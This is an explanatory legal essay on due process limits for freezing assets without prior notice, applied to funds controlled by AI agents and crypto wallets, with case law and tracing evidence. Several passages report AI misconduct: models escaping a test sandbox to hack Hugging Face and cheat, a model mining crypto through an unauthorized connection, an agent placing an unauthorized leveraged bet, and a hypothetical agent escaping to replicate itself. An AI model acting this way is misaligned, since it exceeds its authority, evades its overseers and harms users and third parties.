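# Due process limits on freezing assets without prior notice or hearing

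## Freezing money without warning, and what counts as AI-controlled funds

A freeze is an order or act that stops anyone from moving a sum of money without changing who owns it. Courts, treasuries and police forces use freezes against suspected fraud, theft, terrorist financing and sanctions evasion. They often act before the owner knows, because an owner with a day's warning could send the money out of reach. American and British law both treat this as an exception to the rule that the state must ordinarily hear people before it interferes with their property. Most of the law of freezing concerns what can justify freezing money before a hearing and what the owner must receive afterwards.

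In November 2026, legal notices sent over the blockchain reached about 26,000 cryptocurrency wallet addresses with unidentified holders. *Binance wins $6.5B worldwide freeze served on the blockchain* (Halvorsen, 2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had obtained the freezing order after hackers robbed it in October. The order came from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone that applies English common law. Holders may first learn from the notice that a judge has already forbidden them to spend what is in their wallets. A holder may be one of the thieves, or a trader who accepted the coins as payment two or three transactions after the theft. The freeze does not change who owns the coins, but anyone who wants it lifted will in practice have to come forward, give a name and explain where the coins came from.

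The owner's position is much the same whether the claimant is a private company like Binance or a government, except that a government can sometimes freeze money without asking a judge.

### Freeze and forfeiture, notice and hearing

Forfeiture, the state's permanent taking of property, may follow a freeze but requires a separate proceeding. In October 2026 the US Justice Department's Scam Center Strike Force listed $938.5 million of cryptocurrency from overseas scam networks as "restrained". Victims cannot get that money back until a forfeiture case has gone through court, as Stone (2026) pointed out in *US Has Restrained $938M in Scam Crypto*. In November, a US court authorized the seizure or restraint of more than $1.2 billion in the Binance theft, part of more than $2.7 billion that American agencies and private partners had frozen. Investigators were still pursuing forfeiture, according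 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Court Authorizes Seizure or Restraint of More Than $1.2 Billion* (2026).

Courts accept less procedure for a freeze than for a forfeiture because a freeze can be lifted and the money returned. This reasoning weakens the longer a freeze lasts, because returning the money may not undo the harm. A shop that cannot pay its staff for three months, for example, may have closed by the time it gets its money back.

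Notice means telling the owner that the freeze exists. A hearing means letting the owner respond before someone with the power to lift it. An owner can receive notice without a hearing, as when a message reaches a wallet and nothing follows. A hearing can also be nearly useless if nobody has supplied a statement of reasons, which sets out the facts and legal grounds for the freeze. A judge who hears only the side asking for the order decides ex parte, or "without notice" in current British usage. Because the other side is absent, English law puts a duty of full and frank disclosure on the applicant, who must tell the court what that side would have said.

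Freezing powers differ widely. A US federal court can grant a temporary restraining order (TRO), a short order that is available ex parte and lasts until the court can hold a hearing. After notice, it can grant a preliminary injunction, which holds matters in place until judgment. The US Treasury's sanctions office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), can block property without a court order, which bars all dealings in it. It does so mostly under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). Blocking usually follows designation, the formal decision to put a person or entity on a sanctions list, but OFAC can also block property while it is still deciding, which is called a block pending investigation. In the United Kingdom, a magistrates' court, or the sheriff in Scotland, can make an account freezing order (AFO) under powers that the Criminal Finances Act 2017 added. A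 bank can also stop an account, and the issuer of a stablecoin, a crypto token pegged to a currency, can often disable its tokens at a given address.

### The rules that bind the state

In the United States, the Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fourteenth puts the same limit on the states. For a freeze, due process requires a procedure that gives the owner a fair chance to contest it while a challenge can still help.

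The Fourth Amendment separately bars unreasonable seizures. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) that the government seizes property when it meaningfully interferes with a person's possessory interest in it, which seems broad enough to cover an account whose owner can see the balance but not use it. A seizure normally requires a warrant, which in turn requires probable cause, meaning a fair probability based on specific facts. An American freeze can therefore fail either because the government had too little evidence when it acted or because the owner didn't get a prompt hearing, even if the other requirement was met.

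The United Kingdom has no single constitutional text like these. Its courts apply a common-law duty of fairness, which centers on a person's right to be heard before a public body decides against them. The Human Rights Act 1998 adds rights from the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6 gives everyone the right to a fair hearing, within a reasonable time and before an independent tribunal, when their civil rights are at stake. Article 1 of Protocol 1 protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. Courts generally treat a freeze as a control on the use of possessions, which the Convention permits if it has a basis in law and strikes a fair balance between the public interest and the owner's.

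### The Mathews test and a frozen bank account

American courts decide how much procedure is due with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits after officials reviewed his file, and argued that the government owed him an oral hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court disagreed. He could answer in writing beforehand, a full hearing was available later, and back pay would follow if he won. To get there the Court weighed:

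- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk that the procedure in use will take that interest wrongly, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

If the government freezes a small business's bank account holding $40,000, the private interest is the business's use of the money. That interest is stronger if the account pays wages or rent than if it holds savings. The risk of error depends on how the government identified the account, and is lower with a bank's record of a direct transfer from a victim than with a software score. The government's interest is in keeping the money available until a court decides who should have it.

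Some invented figures show how the balance of interests depends on when the hearing is held. Suppose ten in every hundred such freezes hit the wrong account, and a hearing beforehand would catch six of the ten. If a wrongful freeze of two weeks costs the business $3,000, the prior hearing saves an average of $180 per case. But if half of the owners whose money really is tainted would empty their accounts on being warned, the same hearing loses an average of $18,000 per case (90% of accounts, times one half, times $40,000 per account), far more than it saves. Now suppose the freeze is in place and the choice is between a hearing after two weeks and one after three months, by which time a wrongful freeze has cost the business $20,000. The earlier hearing catches the same six in a hundred and saves about $1,020 per case, and owners can't move the money in the meantime. Against that saving, the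 government can cite little more than an hour or two of court time and the need to get its evidence ready.

No court calculates this to the dollar, though Judge Richard Posner read *Mathews* as roughly this kind of comparison in *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee* (1982), a case about towing illegally parked cars without first notifying their owners. The error rate is usually the hardest figure to find. Across a wide range of figures, though, the risk that the money will be moved is a reason not to warn the owner before a freeze, but it gives almost no support to making the owner wait for a hearing afterwards.

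### Three kinds of AI-controlled funds

AI-controlled funds are money or crypto that an AI agent can move without a person approving each transfer. An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks by operating other software. For due process, the most important difference among cases involving these funds is whether there is an owner who can be given notice and a hearing.

The simplest case is an agent that spends from a known person's account. Companies sold several versions of this in 2026, and not all of them meet the definition. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (November 13, 2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. Because a person approves each payment, for instance with a fingerprint or face scan, the money is not yet under the agent's control. OpenAI expects users to eventually delegate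 purchases entirely, within limits they set beforehand on spending, category or period, according to the company's statement in Steele (2026), *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*. In June, Visa and OpenAI had announced plans for agents to pay without a manual checkout each time, with spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval rules, as Axios reported in *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). In July, the payments company MoonPay unveiled PayBox, a wallet that connects to Claude or ChatGPT and can book flights or shop on Amazon, according to Fortune (2026).

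In June 2026, the exchange Coinbase went further by letting users connect an agent directly to their account, where it can trade and pay within limits they control. According to The Defiant, the agent can either work in an isolated portfolio, with no view of the owner's other holdings, or draw on the main balance. An order freezing the isolated portfolio would leave the owner with the rest of their money, while an order freezing the main balance would block both the owner and the agent from using it.

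In all of these cases, a company controls the agent's access to the money and knows whose money it is. A government can serve that company and notify the customer, so the ordinary law on freezing assets does not need to change.

Whether funds count as AI-controlled is less clear when the agent holds the keys to a wallet that a known person funded. A crypto wallet is controlled by its private key, a secret number that signs transfers, and whoever can use the key can move the coins without a bank's consent. Coinbase also sells a product close to this, Agentic Wallets, which lets agents spend, earn and trade without human approval for each transaction. The Paypers reports that the keys sit in secure hardware, apart from the language model. The agent can therefore have transfers signed but cannot read or extract the key. Owners can also cap what an agent spends in a session and put controls on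 single transactions, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which also reports Coinbase's figure of more than 50 million transactions over x402, the underlying payment protocol. The Trust Wallet Agent Kit similarly lets agents transact on more than 25 blockchains under rules the user defines, according to *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions*, a summary on the OECD's AI incident monitor.

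Here too the owner has full rights, but may be hard for outsiders to identify because a blockchain address carries no name. Spending limits also affect the *Mathews* balance. If a working cap limits an agent to $500 a session, the government will struggle to explain why it had to freeze $50,000 before giving notice.

That leaves a wallet with no identifiable person behind it. Creating a wallet requires no permission or identity check, so an agent with internet access could in principle make its own. The agent would not need a human to fund the wallet either. EconoTimes reported in *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* (2026) that agents on Base, a blockchain network built on Ethereum, can now receive funds as well as transfer and spend them. An agent might also steal funds.

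Failing to identify a person behind a wallet does not show that no person is involved. Neither American nor British law treats an AI system as a person that can own property, so if the coins belong to anyone, they belong to a human being or a company, perhaps the developer, the user who started the agent, or the victim of a theft. A thief may also be controlling a wallet that looks autonomous. Ryan Kirkley, chief executive of Global Settlement Network, asked at an industry panel covered in The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026) whether someone could take over an agent and drain a whole wallet. A wallet run by an AI agent and one run by a thief may look identical on the blockchain, so a freeze of this kind would nearly always rest on suspicion.

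### No known freeze, and no statute made for one

An agent can exceed its authority in any of the three situations. FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, has warned firms about agents that act "beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" (Lichtenberg 2026, *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*). Lichtenberg gives the example of an agent that is told to change $10,000 into Canadian dollars but instead makes an unauthorized leveraged bet and loses all of it. At present nobody has to repay the user. A freeze would not obviously help, because the money would by then belong to whoever took the other side of the bet, probably in good faith.

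The harder case is an agent that escapes its operators. This happened in July 2026, though the incident did not involve money. OpenAI models undergoing a hacking evaluation got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in largely to agents looking for ways to cheat on the test, and reports that they took credentials and some private data. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called it the first real-world loss of control over an AI.

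The closest case to an AI seeking funds for itself came in March 2026, when developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models trying, unprompted, to mine cryptocurrency (earn new coins by doing computing work for a blockchain). *When the sandbox isn't safe* (2026) reports that the model had first made an unauthorized connection to an outside server, but does not mention any coins earned or other assets a court could freeze.

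As of early December 2026, there appears to be no recorded freeze, in the United States, the United Kingdom or elsewhere, of funds held by an AI acting outside its owner's authority. No statute appears to have been written for such a freeze either, though this is less certain because state legislatures and Parliament may have passed measures that drew little notice. The main federal proposals do not seem to cover funds. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an August article from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, lists a bill on transparency and auditing, a bill on incident reporting, and the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*, that act would let federal officials order a model slowed or shut down.

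A government might not learn of such funds in time. California and New York require large AI companies to disclose safety incidents, but as Booth notes, only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. An agent's theft of $10 million would ordinarily fall far below those thresholds. Anyone who learned of the theft and wanted to freeze the money would have to use the general freezing powers and meet their conditions for acting without notice.

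## When the law allows a freeze before any notice or hearing

In the United States, notice and a hearing must normally come before even a temporary loss of property. The owner can recover the property, and perhaps damages, at a later hearing, but as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), that hearing cannot undo a wrongful taking that has already happened. The Court makes an exception for "extraordinary situations", which seven of its decisions between 1969 and 1993 largely define. It upheld the seizure in two of them, one involving household appliances and the other a yacht. It ruled against the freeze in both cases about frozen money.

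### Seven seizures

In *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp.* (1969), a Wisconsin lender claimed $420 on a promissory note. Its lawyer obtained a summons from a court clerk and served it on the borrower's employer, which had to withhold half of the $63.18 in wages it owed her. No judge had reviewed the claim. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the procedure because even a temporary loss of wages can push a family into poverty and nothing about the case required speed. The borrower lived locally, and the lender could easily have brought her to court first. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, noted that a year's interest on the $31.59 withheld was about $3. Justice John Marshall Harlan, who agreed with the majority, saw the loss as the use of her pay during the lawsuit and did not think it was trivial.

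Margarita Fuentes had bought a gas stove and a stereo from Firestone on installments. She still owed about $200 when they fell out over servicing the stove. Firestone filled in a form, a Florida court clerk stamped it, and a deputy sheriff took both items from her home later the same day. In a companion case from Pennsylvania, a deputy sheriff who knew the forms had used them in a custody dispute with his former wife, to have their son's clothes, furniture and toys seized. By four votes to three, the Court struck down both states' laws. Justice Potter Stewart looked at the cases in which it had allowed outright seizure without a hearing and found that they met these conditions:

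- the seizure was directly necessary to protect an important public interest;
- there was a special need to act very quickly;
- a government official had decided, under a narrowly drawn statute, that this particular seizure was necessary and justified.

The Court had allowed seizures without a prior hearing to collect federal taxes, supply a war effort, contain a bank failure or remove contaminated food, but repossessing a stove served only the seller. Stewart accepted that a creditor could sometimes show an "immediate danger" that a debtor would hide or destroy the goods, but neither state had limited its law to such cases. He also rejected the argument that the expense of hearings justified skipping them.

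Two years later, in *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1974), the Court pulled back from *Fuentes* and upheld a seizure made without prior notice or a hearing. A New Orleans store had sought to recover a refrigerator, range, stereo and washing machine on which a customer owed $574.17. Justice Byron White, who had dissented in *Fuentes*, wrote the five-to-four decision. A judge had approved the seizure on sworn facts, the store had posted a $1,125 bond, and the customer could demand an immediate hearing at which the store would have to prove its case. The store also had a lien on the goods that would lapse if the customer passed them on. The Court reasoned that a prior hearing could not protect against that, because the notice might prompt a dishonest buyer to get rid of the goods.

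*Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing Co.*, from the same year, is the closest of the seven to a government freeze of suspect funds. Police in Puerto Rico found marijuana on a leased yacht in early May 1972 and seized the yacht on July 11 without warning anyone. The leasing company, which had known nothing about the drugs, learned of the seizure only when it tried to repossess the yacht over unpaid rent. By then the yacht had already been forfeited to the government. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the *Fuentes* conditions and upheld the seizure because it served law enforcement, officials had made the decision, and people who are warned can sail a yacht away, hide it or sink it. The Court based that last reason on yachts in general, not on any sign that these lessees meant to flee, and the yacht had stayed within reach for two months after the search.

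In *North Georgia Finishing v. Di-Chem* (1975), Di-Chem sued a corporate customer for $51,279.17 and on the same day had a court clerk freeze the customer's bank account in Dalton, Georgia. Di-Chem's president swore that the money was owed and that he had "reason to apprehend the loss" of it, but he didn't give the reason. The freeze lasted from a Friday to the following Monday, when the customer posted a bond to release the account. The U.S. Supreme Court still held the Georgia procedure unconstitutional because no judge had taken part, the affidavit contained only conclusions, and the law provided no early hearing. The Court reached this result even though the owner was a company with a sizable account, not a family living on wages.

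Justice Lewis Powell agreed with the outcome but thought a hearing beforehand was unnecessary. He would have accepted a freeze if the creditor posted security and gave a neutral officer facts showing that the debtor might otherwise remove or spend the assets. A judge would then have to hold a prompt hearing, with the burden on the creditor. Powell also thought the debtor should be able to free the account by posting other security. He wrote only for himself, but his description is a better guide to a workable freeze than anything in the majority opinion.

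The last two cases concern land. John DiGiovanni, who was suing Brian Doehr for assault, asked a Connecticut judge on March 15, 1988, to attach Doehr's house for $75,000. An attachment secures property for a future judgment, and Doehr could still live there. DiGiovanni's affidavit consisted of five one-sentence paragraphs. The judge approved the attachment on March 17, and the sheriff carried it out on March 21. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that attaching the house without prior notice or a hearing violated due process. It used the *Mathews* test, with the private claimant's interest largely taking the place of the government's. A judge had been involved this time, but he had only DiGiovanni's account of the fight, and nobody had alleged that Doehr was about to sell or mortgage the house. The Court added that a properly supported allegation of that kind would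 have justified attaching the house before giving Doehr notice or a hearing.

More than four years after police found drugs at James Daniel Good's home in Hawaii, federal agents seized the house and its four acres. A magistrate judge had found probable cause without hearing from Good. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993) that this did not satisfy due process. Meeting the Fourth Amendment's requirements is not enough, at least when the government seizes property to control it rather than to use it as evidence. Land cannot be moved, and the government could have prevented a sale by recording a notice of the lawsuit. If it had evidence that Good was likely to destroy the property once he knew, it could have sought an ex parte restraining order. The majority was also uneasy about the government's financial stake in forfeitures, and cited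 a 1990 memo in which the Attorney General pressed prosecutors to produce more of them to meet a $470 million target.

### A checklist

These decisions do not add up to a single test. *Mitchell* allowed a private creditor to act with no public purpose beyond the ordinary enforcement of debts, and *Calero-Toledo* allowed police to act without a judge. Still, a government freeze with all of the following features would be hard to attack for lack of prior notice, and each missing feature gives the owner an argument:

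- the property is movable, so that a warned holder could put it out of reach before a hearing;
- the freeze serves a public purpose, such as preserving stolen money for its victims;
- there is specific evidence that this holder is likely to move the money;
- the statute confines freezing without notice to cases that need it;
- a judge, or an official who answers for the decision, has examined the facts;
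- the owner can get a prompt hearing afterwards, at which the government must justify the freeze.

After *Good*, whoever signs the order should also be ready to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. *Good* concerned land, but its reasoning applies easily to an account where only part of the balance is under suspicion.

A general freezing statute is unlikely to list an AI system's ability to move money as a ground for a freeze. To freeze AI-controlled funds of any kind, the official will need to show theft, fraud or another ground that the statute does list.

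### Applying it to an agent's money

Suppose an agent spends from a known person's account through a company such as Coinbase. The money can be moved, but the evidence that it will be moved out of reach may concern the agent rather than the owner. If the owner is innocent and the agent has malfunctioned, warning the owner will probably save the money, because the owner can disconnect the agent. The company may be able to disconnect it even sooner, leaving the owner free to use the account. Freezing the whole balance without notice would then be hard to defend. It would be easier to defend if investigators had evidence that the owner was using the agent as a front. An agent that reads the owner's email could act on a warning before the owner sees it, but disconnecting the agent before telephoning the owner would prevent this in most cases.

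When the agent holds the keys to a wallet that a known person funded, there may be no company that can disconnect it. The harm that notice would cause then depends on how quickly the money can be moved. The figures below are illustrative assumptions that compare the time needed to move each kind of property with the 24 hours between notice and a hearing.

| Property | Assumed time to move it | Lost before the hearing? |
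|---|---|---|
| House | 30 days to sell | No |
| Yacht | 6 hours to leave port | Yes |
| Bank account | 4 hours by wire transfer | Yes |
| Agent's wallet holding $50,000, no cap | 30 seconds | Yes |
| The same wallet, capped at $500 an hour | 100 hours | $12,000 of it |

With the cap in place, at most $12,000 could leave the wallet during a day's notice, and the other $38,000 will still be there when the hearing starts. The government would have a fair case for freezing the $12,000 without notice, but a poor one for freezing the rest. This assumes that the cap works and that nobody can lift it. If the owner can raise the limit from a phone after being warned, the wallet belongs in the row above.

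Once a holder can move money faster than a court can hold a hearing, extra speed doesn't strengthen the case for skipping notice. The bank account and the uncapped wallet are therefore treated the same, although one transfer takes hours and the other seconds. Extra speed does affect how quickly the government has to act. In *Doehr*, six days passed between the application and the attachment, and nobody notified the owner during that time. An agent making one transfer every 30 seconds could pass coins through 17,280 addresses in six days, which is a good reason to have a judge on call at night.

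The last kind of wallet has no identifiable person behind it. Officials could send it a message before the freeze, but whoever or whatever controls the wallet would read it first, so prior notice would help a thief at least as much as an owner. The coins' history will usually provide evidence that they are likely to be moved again. If they left a victim's account on Monday and had passed through nine addresses by Tuesday, it is reasonable to expect another transfer. Transfers at all hours and the lack of a name may make a wallet look automated, but they are not evidence of a crime or a plan to move the coins out of reach, since companies openly sell wallets for software agents.

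An unnamed holder may also have rights in the coins. Fuentes did not fully own her stove, but the Court held that her interest in keeping and using it entitled her to a hearing, whether or not she would have won. A trader who accepted the coins in good faith could make a similar argument without first proving good title.

### If every balance can move in seconds

A lawyer for the owner can argue that the ease of moving money should not be enough to justify a freeze without notice. Nearly all money is now digital, and a warned holder could move almost any of it before a court convened. If that alone creates an extraordinary situation, every bank balance qualifies, and the right to be heard first protects houses and little else. The Supreme Court is unlikely to have intended this, because *Sniadach* and *Di-Chem* were both about money. Even in 1971, a company with a day's notice could have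 moved the money in the Dalton account by writing a check.

The usual reply is that the government must show a danger that this particular holder will move the assets, and there is good support for that view. The decision in *Doehr* depended on the lack of any claim that Doehr was about to transfer his house, and *Good* tied ex parte restraining orders to evidence about the particular owner. State practice also supports it. In its 1991 survey, the Court found that 27 states and the District of Columbia allowed attachment only in some extraordinary circumstance, and that just three states would attach property without either a hearing or some heightened threat to the claimant. Connecticut had a separate list of grounds for acting without notice, including a reasonable likelihood that the defendant had hidden money or was about to take property out of the state. DiGiovanni did not have to show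 any of them, because the law made an exception for real estate. Under rules like these, the ability to move money does not by itself justify a freeze.

Other decisions are less demanding. In the yacht case, the Court relied on the fact that a yacht can be moved, hidden or destroyed. In *Mitchell*, the Court upheld Louisiana's law even though, according to a footnote, the state no longer required a creditor to have good reason to fear that the debtor would dispose of the goods. It was enough that the goods were within the debtor's power. In a sanctions case, *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012), the Ninth Circuit remarked that the potential for asset flight "almost certainly justifies" freezing without notice, though it found that the government had violated due process by giving its reasons late and incompletely.

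So the Constitution does not always require proof that a particular holder is about to flee. But *Mitchell* involved a seller with a lien on the goods it was seizing, and *Calero-Toledo* involved a vessel that the police had already connected to a crime. Neither case gives much support to an official who knows only an account's balance and suspects wrongdoing. For money, the safer reading is that the government needs some fact about the holder or the funds beyond the speed of the payment system. This is not a heavy burden in a theft case, since stealing $2 million and splitting it among several wallets is itself enough evidence. The exception would still cover many cases of suspected crime, but it would not allow freezes without notice in most contract disputes or in most cases where an agent has simply made a bad purchase.

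A newly created wallet has no history to provide such evidence, and a thief or an AI system may wait to move stolen funds until a warning arrives. If the evidence of theft is strong, a court would probably infer the risk of flight from the theft itself. If that evidence is also weak, the government will sometimes have to accept losing the money.

### A hold of a few hours

A brief hold looks like an attractive compromise. An official would stop transfers for, say, six hours, notify the owner during that time, and let a judge decide whether to continue. On $40,000 at 5% a year, the owner would lose $1.37 in interest over those six hours. Black's point about the $3 would seem to apply more strongly here than it did to the wages in *Sniadach*.

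Brevity alone would not exempt a six-hour hold from due process. Stewart wrote in *Fuentes* that the Fourteenth Amendment "draws no bright lines" between deprivations of three, ten or fifty days. The length of a deprivation affects what form the hearing should take, but only a trivial deprivation requires no hearing. The freeze in *Di-Chem* lasted a weekend, and the Court still found the procedure unconstitutional. Six hours is shorter than any deprivation in these cases, and a court might call it trivial for a savings account on a Sunday. A court would be less likely to do so for a business that missed its payroll or a trader who could not sell as the price fell.

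A hold that lasts only hours is a freeze without notice and needs the same kind of justification, but it is much easier to justify. The private interest is smaller, a mistake does less damage before it is corrected, and the official can notify the owner at once because the money can no longer leave. *Mitchell* supports this design because the Court gave weight to an immediate hearing that minimized the period of one-sided control. None of the seven cases decided whether an official could impose such a hold without a judge. It would probably survive a due process challenge if a narrow statute required specific evidence and the hold ended automatically unless a judge extended it.

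The hold has to last until a judge can rule. If it expires after six hours and no judge is available until the next morning, the owner, now warned, can move the assets overnight, which is what skipping notice was meant to prevent. The statute should also set an outer limit so that court delays cannot extend the hold for weeks.

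## How strong the evidence must be, and how often freezes hit the wrong people

The government needs more evidence of wrongdoing to freeze money under some powers than under others. A magistrate in England can freeze an account on reasonable suspicion, while a US judge must usually find that the government will probably win its case before granting an injunction.

### Four standards

Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), an applicant for a preliminary injunction must show that it is likely to win, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favors it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts use much the same test for a temporary restraining order. "Likely to win" usually means a better than even chance, although some federal appeals courts accept a weaker case if refusing the order would do far more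 harm than granting it.

Probable cause is a lower standard. The U.S. Supreme Court has refused to put a percentage on it, but *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003) illustrates the level. Police found cocaine in a car with three men inside, none of whom admitted owning it. The Court held that the officers had probable cause to arrest one of the men, Joseph Pringle, because they could reasonably infer that any or all of them were involved.

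A UK account freezing order requires reasonable grounds to suspect that the money came from crime or that someone intends to use it for crime. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), a money-laundering case, the English Court of Appeal described suspicion as thinking there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that the relevant facts exist. For the grounds to be "reasonable", there must also be facts that would lead a sensible outsider to the same suspicion.

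OFAC officials decide whether they have reason to believe that a target fits the criteria in an executive order. If the owner sues, the court considers whether the decision was arbitrary and whether the agency's own record contains substantial evidence for it. Evidence is substantial if a reasonable person could accept it as enough to support the decision, even if the judge would have weighed it differently. The record can include press reports, hearsay and sometimes classified material that the owner never sees.

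A broad legal ground also reduces what officials have to prove. In *Diegelmann v. Bessent* (July 2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld sanctions on two German precious-metals traders and three affiliated companies for operating in Russia's metals and mining sector. They had bought refined metal, including gold bars, from Russian sellers. According to Morgan Lewis's *DC Circuit Endorses Broad Reach of US Sanctions* (2026), the court held that buying the metal was enough, so OFAC did not have to show that anyone had mined or refined it.

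### What the government would have to prove about the AI

Control by an AI is not an offence, so proving it would not be enough to justify a freeze. Under most of these standards, the government would not have to prove AI control.

| Standard | Evidence of wrongdoing | Evidence about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of success (US injunction) | The coins are probably stolen, or the government will probably win on some other claim | Useful for showing that the money is likely to disappear before judgment |
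| Probable cause (US warrant) | A fair probability that these coins are connected to a crime | None required |
| Reasonable grounds to suspect (UK order) | Facts suggesting a real possibility that the coins came from crime or are meant for it | None required, unless the suspicion concerns what the agent will do next |
| Review of OFAC's record | Substantial evidence that a person or group meets the criteria and has an interest in the coins | Enough to connect the agent to that person or group |

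The hardest legal question is whether an AI acting alone can produce the proceeds of a crime, because theft and fraud require a person with a guilty state of mind. If someone told the agent to steal, the agent is only a tool. If no person intended the agent to take the money, there may legally be no theft or fraud, and a warrant or an AFO based on either could fail. That would be awkward, because a wallet that nobody controls may be the most important to freeze.

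This probably won't matter in the first days of a case. Coins that left a victim's account without permission are good evidence that somebody committed a crime, and officials do not have to name a culprit to get a warrant or an AFO. It would become a problem later if logs showed that no person was involved. The victim could still sue to recover the coins and ask for an injunction, because a civil claim for the return of property generally does not depend on the taker's intent.

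A freeze is harder to justify by danger than by theft. Suppose an agent has escaped its developer, earned money by doing honest freelance work, and is renting servers to run more copies of itself. Many people would want to stop it, but renting servers is not a crime, so officials would need evidence of something else, such as breaking into a computer or using stolen credentials. OFAC could not easily step in, because IEEPA requires a declared emergency over a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property. The courts have also limited what counts as property. Tornado Cash is a service that hides the origin of coins using smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In November 2024, the Fifth Circuit held that OFAC could not sanction those contracts because they were not "property" under the statutes, as Volkman, Cieplak and colleagues report. Coins in an agent's wallet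 would still be property, but a program that nobody owns or can change might not be.

### Evidence that an agent controls a wallet

Company logs are the best evidence of whether a person asked for a transfer. The company that runs the model may have a record of the user's instructions and of each command the agent sent to the wallet. The wallet company can show whose credentials requested a signature and what limits the owner had set. Together, these records can often settle the question, but they are less useful if a thief has stolen the user's credentials, since the thief will look like the user. An agent running a downloadable model on rented servers may leave no such records.

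Knowing who holds a private key narrows down who could have moved the coins, but it doesn't show which of them did. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, notes that agents often need access to their users' keys. The owner and the agent can then both sign transfers, and their signatures look the same.

The word "agent" also covers systems that can't move money. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) reviewed 317 works and sorted the designs into five groups, from read-only analysis to autonomous signing and teams of agents. An agent that drafts a transfer for a person to sign does not control the funds. An affidavit that describes a wallet only as "used by an AI agent" omits whether the agent controls the funds, which is the fact a judge would most need.

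An AI agent that signs its own transfers may still be fully under its operator's control. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) criticizes the claim that a wallet makes an agent autonomous, since operators can still shut down the model or the servers it needs. To show that an agent is out of control, investigators would need evidence that its operator had tried to stop it and failed, or that it had no operator.

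Transaction patterns are the weakest evidence. Trading bots were making transfers around the clock long before language models existed, so constant activity doesn't prove that an AI agent runs a wallet. There appears to be no established error rate for telling an agent's wallet from one run by a person or an ordinary bot. Patterns are even less useful for showing purpose. According to *Know Your Intent* (2025), existing methods of analyzing blockchain transactions focus on structure and amounts and are poor at identifying what users intend. A thief splitting up stolen coins and an owner spreading savings among several wallets can produce the same pattern.

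### Tracing software in *Sterlingov*

Blockchain tracing can connect a wallet to a theft, which is usually what the law requires, but it cannot show whether an AI controls the wallet. The leading American ruling on the reliability of tracing came in *United States v. Sterlingov*, in which prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that pooled users' bitcoin to hide where it came from. Two government experts had relied on Reactor, tracing software made by Chainalysis. The defense called the software junk science with no peer review and no known false-positive rate.

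In February 2024, Judge Randolph Moss ruled that the jury could hear evidence from Reactor, a blockchain analytics program. *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024) explains his reasoning under *Daubert*, the Supreme Court decision that governs expert evidence in federal courts. Reactor's main method relies on "co-spending". A bitcoin payment can draw on coins at several addresses, and the sender needs the private key to each, so one person or company very likely controls them all. The defense's own expert called this method highly reliable. She called a second method, which identifies a service by patterns in its transactions, "error-prone", but Moss doubted her because her employer was developing a competing version.

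Chainalysis had not recorded how often Reactor was wrong. Moss relied instead on other checks, including results from another firm's software and undercover FBI transactions, which agents had used to identify five Bitcoin Fog addresses by hand. Reactor had found four of the five. One government expert testified that she knew of no false positives.

This is weak evidence of a low error rate. Software that was wrong about one address in ten would still identify four in a row correctly about 66% of the time, and an expert may not know about errors that nobody has looked for. The defense's data had problems too. Mastercard, which had bought the tracing firm where the defense expert worked, withdrew her testimony and told the court that the data behind it was "unverifiable and unauditable", according to Fortune (2024).

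The prosecution also had evidence from outside the software, including internet address records, forum posts and materials found in Sterlingov's possession, according to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024). Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the D.C. Circuit has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable. The case therefore supports the use of tracing alongside other evidence more strongly than it supports a freeze based on a software result alone.

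A judge considering a warrant will rarely examine the software this closely. As Schwinger explains, the *Daubert* test governs expert testimony at trial, and the evidence behind a warrant does not always have to meet it. An ex parte application can therefore rely on a tracing result that no opponent has questioned. An applicant who knows of a weakness in the method should disclose it, since a freeze obtained by misleading the court may be lifted.

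### Measured errors in tracing

Before *Sterlingov*, researchers lacked a good way to measure these errors. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) pointed out that the software could not be tested against a standard set of wallets with known owners, because none existed, so nobody could attach a probability to a match as experts do with DNA.

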